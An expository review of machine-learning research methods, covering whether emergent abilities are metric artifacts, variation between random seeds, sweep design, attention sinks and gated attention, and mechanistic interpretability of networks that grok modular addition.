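Accuracy per token rises by 0.2 from each row to the next, but the score rises by 14 points the first time and 42 the second. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 20 questions, a model in the first row would score zero about 53% of the time, so it would seem to lack an ability it partly has. We can also work backwards from scores to accuracy per digit. If we treat each answer to a three-digit sum as four independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% accuracy per digit. Real digits are not independent, because of carrying, but the leap between the last two models now looks much like steady progress over a large increase in size.

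Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers with token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, and the curves became much smoother. On larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance. They also designed an experiment to produce apparent emergence in image networks. The creators of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, had already seen jumps disappear when they gave partial credit, and Wei and colleagues had found that loss usually improved smoothly where accuracy jumped. But Wei and colleagues had also found exceptions, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where the jump remained even with partial credit.

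Berti and colleagues dispute the stronger reading, that emergent abilities do not exist. They note that answering 2724 instead of 9724 is only one token away from the correct sum but off by 7,000. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic skill, though it can still reveal steady progress that exact scoring hides. Their more serious objection is to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent tasks. A task qualified only if the gap between a model family's best and worst scores exceeded 100 times the median difference between successive scores. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of only 8.5, far below the threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

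Later work supports the narrower conclusion that all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump but does not explain every jump. In 2024 Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many checkpoints during training. On several benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then rose sharply. The jump still appeared under two continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues describe experiments that mixed synthetic biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing from them. This transition appeared in validation loss, which is also a continuous metric.

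In 2025 Sun and Wang reached a more sceptical conclusion from two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition as model size increased. However, a leaderboard pools models with different designs and training data, so the pooled curve would be gradual even if each family jumped sharply at a different size.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that emergence requires a new and usually smaller description of the system, one that predicts its behaviour without the details of individual weights and activations. They want the debate to move away from performance curves, because the shape of a curve does not show whether such a description exists. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and say that most of the 137 abilities remain untested against it.

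### Chance variation between seeds

Most curves of ability against model size use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instead trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size. For one task, addition, they trained 200 networks per size that differed only in seed. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers to see whether they had learned a general method.

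The smallest networks all failed. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly failed the longer sums and one that mostly solved them. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size would see a jump wherever the runs at two neighbouring sizes came from different clusters. In a similar counting task, one seed produced a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line, with the same data and hyperparameters. Reusing a seed across sizes does not help, because the starting parameters it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those in a large one.

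To check whether exact scoring had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The clusters remained. They first appeared at three layers in one series of runs and at two attention heads per layer in another, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. So there was a minimum size, but someone who trained one network at each size would probably have placed it too high.

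They also ran a version with real language models. Training dozens of these from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B and reset its final attention layer and output layer in 80 different random ways. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. With 5% exam questions, most of the models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. A model three times larger did so consistently at 10%. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the 80 models shared most of their pretrained parameters and much of the difference between the groups was in whether they followed the answer format.

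Seeds matter just as much when a researcher records that a phenomenon was absent. If it occurs in a fraction *p* of runs under some condition, the probability that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with *n* misses, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a phenomenon is absent from all 3 runs with different seeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is 63%, so it could still occur in most runs. The limit falls to 26% with 10 seeds and to 5% with 59. Similarly, a phenomenon that appears in all 3 runs could have a true rate of only 37%.

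Few laboratories can afford to train 59 copies of a large model, but small networks are much cheaper. Each of the addition runs finished within six hours on a single GPU. Training small networks with many random seeds can show whether outcomes cluster, and therefore how far to trust a single run at a larger size.

### Planning the sweep

The smallest sweep starts from one baseline and changes one factor at a time. With six factors and three values for each, this takes 13 runs, whereas trying every combination takes 729, not counting repeats with new seeds. This works only if each factor has the same effect whatever the other settings are. That condition failed in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where widening a one-layer network never enabled it to solve the longer problems but widening a deeper one did. A researcher who started from a one-layer baseline would have wrongly concluded that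 width didn't matter.

Such a dependence between factors is called an interaction, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, give numbers from which one can calculate its size. They added a gate to attention heads, a set of learned multipliers between zero and one that depend on the current token and scale the head's output. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. These are their results for models with 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

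| | Learning rate 0.004 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 7.421 | 9.195 |
| With gate | 7.288 | 7.325 |

If we started from the top left and changed one factor at a time, we would find that the gate lowers perplexity by 0.133 and the higher learning rate raises it by 1.774. If these effects simply added up, a model with both changes would have a perplexity of 9.062. It actually has a perplexity of 7.325, because the gate removes nearly all the harm done by the higher learning rate. We could learn this only from a run with both changes. When there are too many combinations to run, a reasonable compromise is to screen the factors one at a time, then test those that matter in combination with each other and with the learning rate.

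The learning rate needs this special treatment because it can distort almost any comparison. At a learning rate of 0.008, the gate seems about 14 times as beneficial as it does at 0.004, mostly because the model without it trains badly at the higher rate. In most of their experiments with models of this kind, Qiu and colleagues used settings tuned for the model without the gate. This puts the gate at a disadvantage, which makes the gains they report more believable but can also hide part of the benefit. When they raised the learning rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 in a longer run with one trillion tokens, the gated model improved, while training without the gate diverged.

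Each condition therefore needs its own tuned learning rate. A fair comparison uses the same number of trials for every condition, picks the learning rate with the lowest validation loss, and extends the range if the best value lies at its edge. In the trillion-token comparison, 0.008 was the highest rate tried, so the gated model might have done better still at a higher one. Tuning for validation loss is safer than tuning for the phenomenon, which would favour settings that produce it. The original procedure for finding lottery tickets is also highly sensitive to training hyperparameters.

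Unequal tuning can also give a misleading picture of where a phenomenon occurs. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured the share of heads with attention sinks. The share was 18.6% at the lowest learning rate, 51.5% at a rate eight times higher, and 39.2% when they doubled the rate again. Changing the activation function in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised the share from 46.0% to 69.3% at a fixed learning rate. Changing the learning rate had a larger effect than this, so tuning could explain some of the increase. But both models had the same perplexity, and across the three highest learning rates, where perplexity was also similar, the share varied by only 12 points. The activation function may well matter, but the comparison would be more convincing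 if each model were tuned separately.

### A map of attention sinks

Gu and colleagues mapped attention sinks in unusual detail. They first examined existing models and found sinks even in one with 14 million parameters. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens, so the text didn't need to be meaningful for sinks to form. Further training to follow instructions made little difference.

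To study causes, they had to train models themselves. Their baseline was a transformer with about 60 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens, and 18.2% of its heads developed a sink. They then varied one aspect of the set-up at a time.

| What they varied | Where sinks appeared | Where they weakened, moved or disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | From between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, out of 20,000 | Absent before then |
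| Learning rate | At the baseline rate | Later and weaker at lower rates, even with extra steps |
| Amount of data | With 5 billion tokens | Absent with much less data and the same number of steps |
| Weight decay | 15% of heads at 0, 41% at 0.5 | 6% at 2, almost none at 5 |
| Method of encoding token positions | All six options, including no explicit encoding (18–36%) | None |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations | Before each block (18%) or after it (14%) | None |
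| Attention span | When each token could attend far enough back | Absent with a short span |
| Random tokens at the start of training texts | One random token (27%) | With two, the sink moved to the second token |
| Attention weights | Whenever the usual softmax weights added up to one | Almost absent for sigmoid weights with no fixed total (0.4%) |

The weight decay results show why a sweep needs a wide range. At 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the share of heads with a sink stayed between 15.2% and 15.4%, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that weight decay was irrelevant. The absence of sinks at the highest value is weaker evidence than it seems, because that model had barely learned anything. Its validation loss was 5.24, compared with 3.73 at baseline. Recording where a phenomenon is absent is therefore useful only if the record also shows whether training worked.

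The last row is more informative because training succeeded. A softmax forces each head's weights to add up to one, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each weight independently, and sinks almost vanished while validation loss improved slightly. When they forced the sigmoid weights to add up to one, sinks returned in 30% of heads. In models with one billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%, with nearly the same validation loss (3.10 instead of 3.07). The 0.3 threshold is meant for weights that add up to one, so they had to rescale the other models' weights before measuring sinks.

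Another experiment tested what the first token does for a head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector from each available token. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the output. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, and no head still had a sink on the first token. Adding a learned value without a key hardly changed the original sinks. This supports the idea that a sink is a place to put unneeded attention, especially since the first token's value vectors are unusually small in ordinary models.

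Cases where existing models had no attention sink were also informative. When Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA and Mistral models a single token repeated 64 times, no head had a sink on the first token. They proved that, with the position encoding in these models, the repeated tokens all have the same internal representation, so nothing distinguishes the first one. GPT2-XL encodes positions differently, and 62% of its heads still had a sink.

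Most of this map comes from small models and changes to a single baseline, so it could miss interactions between factors. The main tables also give only one figure per setting, so a small difference, such as 18.2% versus 20.4% for two position encodings, could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the much larger effects, such as the near disappearance of sinks with independent weights.

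### Explanations and new designs

Much of the later work is about how sinks relate to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few of the numbers that represent a token inside the model. These often occur on the same tokens as sinks. In the models that *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examines, one layer greatly enlarges the representation of the first token and makes it almost identical across texts, and sinks consistently appear in the layers that follow. The paper concludes that sinks come from this collapse in the representation, not from the softmax.

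Sun and colleagues describe a similar path in existing models, then show that sinks can form without it. They trained models with extra normalisation after each block, which limits the size of the activations. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink barely moved, from 46.0% to 44.7%. In another variant, the largest activation was only 92 and the share was 42.0%. Conversely, when they computed the training loss only at positions between 1,024 and 4,096, so that the model was never trained to predict from short contexts, the share fell to 13.0% while the largest activation grew to 38,470.

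Massive activations therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread sinks. They may still be how sinks usually form in standard models, which *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* examines. Its argument against the softmax is harder to reconcile with the sigmoid experiments, in which sinks returned once the weights had to sum to one.

Gu and colleagues' account of when sinks emerge also needed a correction. They had reported that changing the number of heads did not affect whether sinks emerge, but Sun and colleagues found that the size of each head strongly affects how common sinks are. Increasing head size from 8 to 128 dimensions raised the share of sinks from 4.1% to 46.0%, probably because larger heads have more room to separate the first token's key from all others. The two results are compatible if "emerge" means only that some sinks appear, but someone who read only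 the first paper could easily have dismissed head size as a factor.

The gates introduced above were effective at removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average in their baseline and 4.8% with a gate. Sun and colleagues used a gate to reduce the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%. The two baselines are similar only by coincidence, because one is an average weight and the other counts heads above a threshold. The learning rate can't explain the drop that Sun and colleagues found, at least within the range they tested, where the share never fell below 18.6%.

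Sun and colleagues also tried gates that could not respond to the current text. A gate with fixed learned values left the share at 42.2%, and one that depended only on a token's position left it at 41.1%. They concluded that a sink is a makeshift gate. A head can put its attention on the first token to reduce its own contribution when distant text doesn't help, and a model with a proper gate doesn't need to do this.

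Further tests of gates give mixed results. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate reduced both sinks and massive activations in a model with 410 million parameters. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate lowered the average largest activation by 52%, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the first token fell by 17%, but this was within the variation between seeds, so a single pair of runs could have led someone to mistake it for a small effect of the gate. The pilot does not refute the larger experiments, but it adds to the evidence that sinks and massive activations can change separately.

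Sinks may have different causes in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them to a circuit in that older model, and notes that other models lack individual components of the circuit but still have sinks. The paper concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks across architectures, and that a remedy developed for one model may fail in another. Researchers can use an operational definition to identify which models have a sink, but the definition may group together behaviours that arise in different ways.

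## How do you find the mechanism behind it?

To learn why a model has an attention sink, a researcher has to examine the computation inside the network. Hobbhahn called this step "zooming in". In *Marius' alignment agenda*, he named Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's work on grokking as one of the two projects closest to what he had in mind. They reverse-engineered a small network that adds numbers. Other researchers have since studied many networks trained on the same task and revised parts of the explanation.

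### What each tool can show

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph contains an animal. Three of its hidden units each output 1 if there is an animal and 0 if there isn't, and the network answers "animal" when

*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 0 · *h*₃ > 0.5

A researcher who doesn't know this formula can start with observation. She can look at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, or train a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether there is an animal. She can also fit a feature dictionary, a long list of patterns learned so that adding a few of them together roughly reproduces any given set of activations. She then tries to name each pattern by looking at the inputs where it appears. All these methods would pick out *h*₃ as readily as the other two units, although *h*₃ has no effect on the answer. Observation can show that an activation correlates with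 a property, but not that the network uses that activation.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes, for example by setting a unit to zero. If the researcher ablates either *h*₁ or *h*₂ on a photograph of a dog, the sum falls from 2 to 1 and the answer stays the same. The network gets the dog wrong only when she ablates both. Ablation therefore tests whether a component is necessary while everything else stays in place, and a backup elsewhere in the network can hide its importance. Ablation can also make a component seem more important than it is, because the unit may never normally output zero, and the rest of the network may fail only because it receives an unusual input. Replacing the unit's output with its average often disrupts the network less.

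Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a network into another. If the researcher copies *h*₁ from the dog run into a run on a photograph of a truck, the sum rises from 0 to 1 and the network answers "animal". Copying *h*₃ changes nothing. Patching reveals a causal effect that ablating single units missed. But the result depends on the direction of the copy. If she copies *h*₁ from the truck run into the dog run, the answer remains "animal", because *h*₂ is still 1.

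All these tools examine a finished network, whose parts developed together. They can't show whether training could have produced an equally good classifier without animal units. To find out, the researcher has to change the training.

### Does the network need the component at all?

Image classifiers usually contain units that respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. Researchers have long treated such class-selective units as a key to what a network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured the selectivity of a unit as

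SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on trucks and 0.3 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with no preference and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class.

Ablation studies had produced conflicting results on whether selective units matter. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues found, using single-unit ablation among other methods, that selective units were no more important than units with no clear preference. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for single units, but when they ablated many units cumulatively, selectivity seemed to help. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes often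 rose, so overall accuracy could stay the same.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

Training penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. Each setting of α was used to train 20 networks with different seeds. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only 2%. Increasing selectivity, even slightly, made every network significantly worse.

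A network might remain selective for trucks despite such a penalty if the selectivity is spread across several units, each of which looks unselective alone. Leavitt and Morcos therefore also searched for the most selective linear combinations of units, and found that the penalty had suppressed selectivity in those too. They concluded that networks do not need class-selective units to classify images. The index limits this conclusion somewhat, because a unit that carries information about several classes gets a low score.

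The experiment also leaves open whether ablating the selective units would harm an ordinary network. Such a network might depend heavily on them even though another network, trained differently, does as well without them. Someone who wants to repair or monitor an existing network needs to know whether it depends on these units, while someone who wants to know how image classification works in general needs to know whether it can be done without them.

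### Taking apart a network that adds

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *P*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking, trained two-layer transformers on several such algorithmic tasks. Lieberum reduced the set-up to a one-layer transformer and noticed that its internal values were periodic, rising and falling at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. Nanda then worked out from the weights what the network was computing. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) contains the full analysis.

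The researchers' network adds two numbers modulo 113. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign, and it has four attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, with strong weight decay, for 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with all five random seeds they plotted.

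The periodic patterns were a reason to apply a Fourier transform to the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies, and a wave with frequency *k* completes *k* cycles over the list. Only six frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding matrix, which converts each input number into a list of 128 values. The later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

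Waves are useful for this task because they turn addition into rotation. On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at an angle *A* of 270° and 5 is at an angle *B* of 150°. Suppose the network knows only the cosine and sine of each angle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

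sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate, at angle *C*, the score

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

The correct answer, 2, has a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 have a score of 0.87, and all other answers have lower scores. According to Nanda and colleagues, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of the inputs, the attention and feed-forward layers do the multiplications, and the output weights compute the final score.

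With 113 numbers on the circle, a single slow wave hardly separates neighbouring answers. At frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next one scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from its five frequencies. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2, because the waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel out next to it.

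Several observations support this account. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, describe the map from neurons to output scores with an error below 0.55%. The predicted cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. The five-wave formula explains 95% of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

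The researchers then intervened on the network by replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with values calculated from the formulas, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. That improvement matters little in practice, since the original loss was already 0.00000024, but it shows that the rest of the output was not reducing the loss. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

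### Following the mechanism through training

The mechanism might form gradually even though test accuracy jumps. To track its formation, Nanda and colleagues used their ablations to define two progress measures, quantities that change more smoothly than the behaviour and reveal a change before it is visible.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the output scores except a constant and the sum waves, cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*), at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the final mechanism alone.
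- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network could do on those examples without the mechanism. Memorised answers should survive this, because they do not depend on a few particular waves.

The researchers computed both measures at checkpoints throughout training and divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
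|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network fits its training examples just as well without the key frequencies, so it must be fitting them some other way. In the second, training loss stays near zero, but removing the key frequencies raises it more and more, so the network is coming to depend on the general method even for examples it has already memorised. The total size of the weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change. In the third phase, the weights shrink sharply and the embedding and output weights become concentrated on a few frequencies. The researchers interpret this as the removal of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers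 to new sums. Test accuracy therefore jumps after the general mechanism has formed. Weight decay or some other regulariser appears necessary in this set-up, since the networks did not grok without one. In 2023, Varma and colleagues studied why training shifts the network to the general method.

These measures cannot yet serve as an early warning, because calculating either one requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues learned from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says researchers usually work this way, analysing the completed mechanism and then going back to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when the jump will happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work for one small network.

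### The clock and the pizza

The method described above multiplies values from one input by values from the other. Attention can do this because a head's weights depend on the input and multiply other values that also depend on it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what a network does when it can't use attention this way. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. But the network with constant attention appeared to use a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza to distinguish it from Nanda's clock.

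The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two inputs. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5), so their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which is halfway out from the centre at an angle of 210°. The sum 1 + 1 also equals 2, and its midpoint is on the rim at 30°, exactly opposite. In general, the midpoint is

cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × [cos((*A* + *B*)/2), sin((*A* + *B*)/2)]

so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This requires an absolute value, since both ends of a line must give the same answer. Ordinary neurons can compute one easily, because |*x*| is the positive part of *x* plus the positive part of −*x*. The resulting score for each candidate is

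|cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

The first factor is that the algorithm can't tell the candidate answers apart when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, for example, 10 and 4 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, every line passes through it, and all candidates score zero. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Circles with different frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so a network can reduce its errors by combining several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it reached 91.4% and the ordinary transformer reached 100%.

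The two algorithms differ in ways that can be measured in a trained network. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the output. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues found that the effects of changing each embedding were 99% similar in the constant-attention network but 33% similar in the ordinary one. The score of the correct answer also depends on the distance between the inputs in the pizza algorithm, but not in the clock algorithm. On a scale where 0 means that distance fully determines this score, the value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

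Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as network width and attention strength varied. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used methods that involved no circle at all. These results cast doubt on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it fails even for modular addition, researchers may learn little about other networks by explaining one.

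### One algorithm after all?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock does not arise naturally. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the feed-forward neurons by frequency, and plotted all the inputs by each group's activity. The clock predicts a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point. Both networks instead showed a filled disc, as the pizza predicts, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation.

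They explain this by the form of the neurons. Before its nonlinearity, each neuron adds a wave in the first input to a wave in the second:

cos(2π*fa*/*n* + φ₁) + cos(2π*fb*/*n* + φ₂)

where *f* is the frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts. If the two shifts are equal within each neuron, the group produces a disc. If they are independent, it produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, a circle is impossible. Across hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of transformer had nearly equal shifts. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, produced a torus.

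This is strong evidence that the two transformers represent their inputs in the same way at this stage, but their outputs still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some dependence on the distance between inputs in both transformers, though the scores of 0.17 and 0.85 are far apart. Whether the transformers use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail we include in describing an algorithm.

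In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a more abstract description that covers both the clock and the pizza. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no such factors, but a wave can also narrow the answer to a group of candidates. At frequency 14, answers that are 8 apart get nearly the same score, because 14 × 8 = 112, almost one full cycle of 113. Frequency 35 gives high scores to a different group, and there an answer that is off by 8 scores close to −1. Only the correct answer scores well at every frequency.

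A description this general could fit almost any network that uses waves, so it needs a prediction that could fail. McCracken and colleagues derived one for the number of frequencies. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random, there is at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores at least a fraction δ of the maximum below the correct one, provided that

*m* > 2 ln *n* / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

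For *n* = 113 and δ = 0.1, the right side of the formula is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Nanda's network used five. For a modulus ten times as large, the formula gives only six. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention on moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in all three.

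*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the details in a two-layer network without attention that adds modulo 23. Each of the network's 512 neurons settles on one frequency. Each neuron's output is the correct signal plus unwanted terms that depend on that neuron's shift. Because the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, most of the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons' outputs. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, and prove that in an idealised version two false peaks remain, at twice each input. For 3 + 8, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer (11), 4.75 for 6 and 16, and −1 for all other answers.

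The proof assumes neurons that square their input, while the trained network used a rule that sets negative values to zero. To justify this assumption, He et al. replaced the trained network's rule with others. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers or absolute values, but fell to 3.6% with cubes and to 4.1%, about the level of guessing, with no nonlinearity. So the network depends on the part of the rule that treats *x* and −*x* alike, which the pizza also relies on.

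He and colleagues also studied which frequency each neuron learns. At the start of training, a neuron contains a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency with the largest initial size and the best-matched shifts between the input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. This explains why the five frequencies in Nanda's network have no special significance.

Their account of grokking differs from the earlier one. In Nanda's network, the weights shrank while the general mechanism formed, but in theirs, the weights were still growing when test loss fell sharply, and weight decay dominated only later. The division into phases may therefore depend on the network and its settings. Their network also shows how test accuracy can mislead. They trained on 75% of all pairs, so about three quarters of the test pairs, such as 3 + 8, had their mirror image, 8 + 3, in the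 training set. The network got these right through memorisation, before it could handle any pair that was new in both orders.

### Comparing with a random network

An analysis can produce a sensible-looking explanation even when the network has learned nothing. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most for a classifier's decision, are a clear example. Most methods calculate them from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. A map that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat can make it look as if the network recognises cats by their ears.

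In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe how Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018. They gave networks new random parameters, or trained them on shuffled labels, and recomputed the saliency maps. Many methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Gradient methods and human vision both emphasise edges, so the maps looked right to people whether or not they reflected anything the network had learned. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found in a separate study that seeing saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers.

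The remedy is to run the same analysis on a network with random parameters and measure how much the results differ. Adebayo and colleagues measured the difference mostly with a rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels by importance. Feature dictionaries need the same control, because work published in 2025 found that dictionaries fitted to untrained transformers can also look interpretable. If a researcher can name as many patterns in a random network as in a trained one, the names are not evidence that training created those patterns.

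The control matters for claims about grokking too. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained on heavily mislabelled sums still contained useful shifts. The networks were 0.40% accurate, but idealised networks built from their shifts reached 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there, which fits the gradual formation that Nanda and colleagues saw. However, whoever builds the idealised network supplies part of the solution, namely the shape of the waves and how they combine. Building one from the shifts of an untrained network would show how much of the 95.8% comes from those supplied parts.

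Images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible can mislead even when the network is well trained. Leavitt and Morcos describe an example from Ferenc Huszár, a neuron that responds to images of random static. A method that searches for the single best input may return a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all static images. But if each image has 2,352 numbers that vary around grey with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every static image is about 48 units away from grey. It helps to show the generated image alongside ordinary inputs that activate the neuron, and to report how typical it is of them.

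### When several mechanisms fit

A control with random parameters can show that an explanation depends on what the network has learned, but other explanations may fit equally well. For example, a network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then subtract the second result from the first. It could also compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then add the results. Both methods give the same output in all four cases, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them.

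A probe would not answer the question either, because it could find "both" in a network that never computes it as a separate step. "Both" equals half of (first input + second input − output), so a probe with access to these three values could calculate it. A researcher who expected the first mechanism would then appear to have confirmed it. Activation patching is more useful here, because if the network uses the supposed "both" unit, changing that unit should change the answer in a predictable way.

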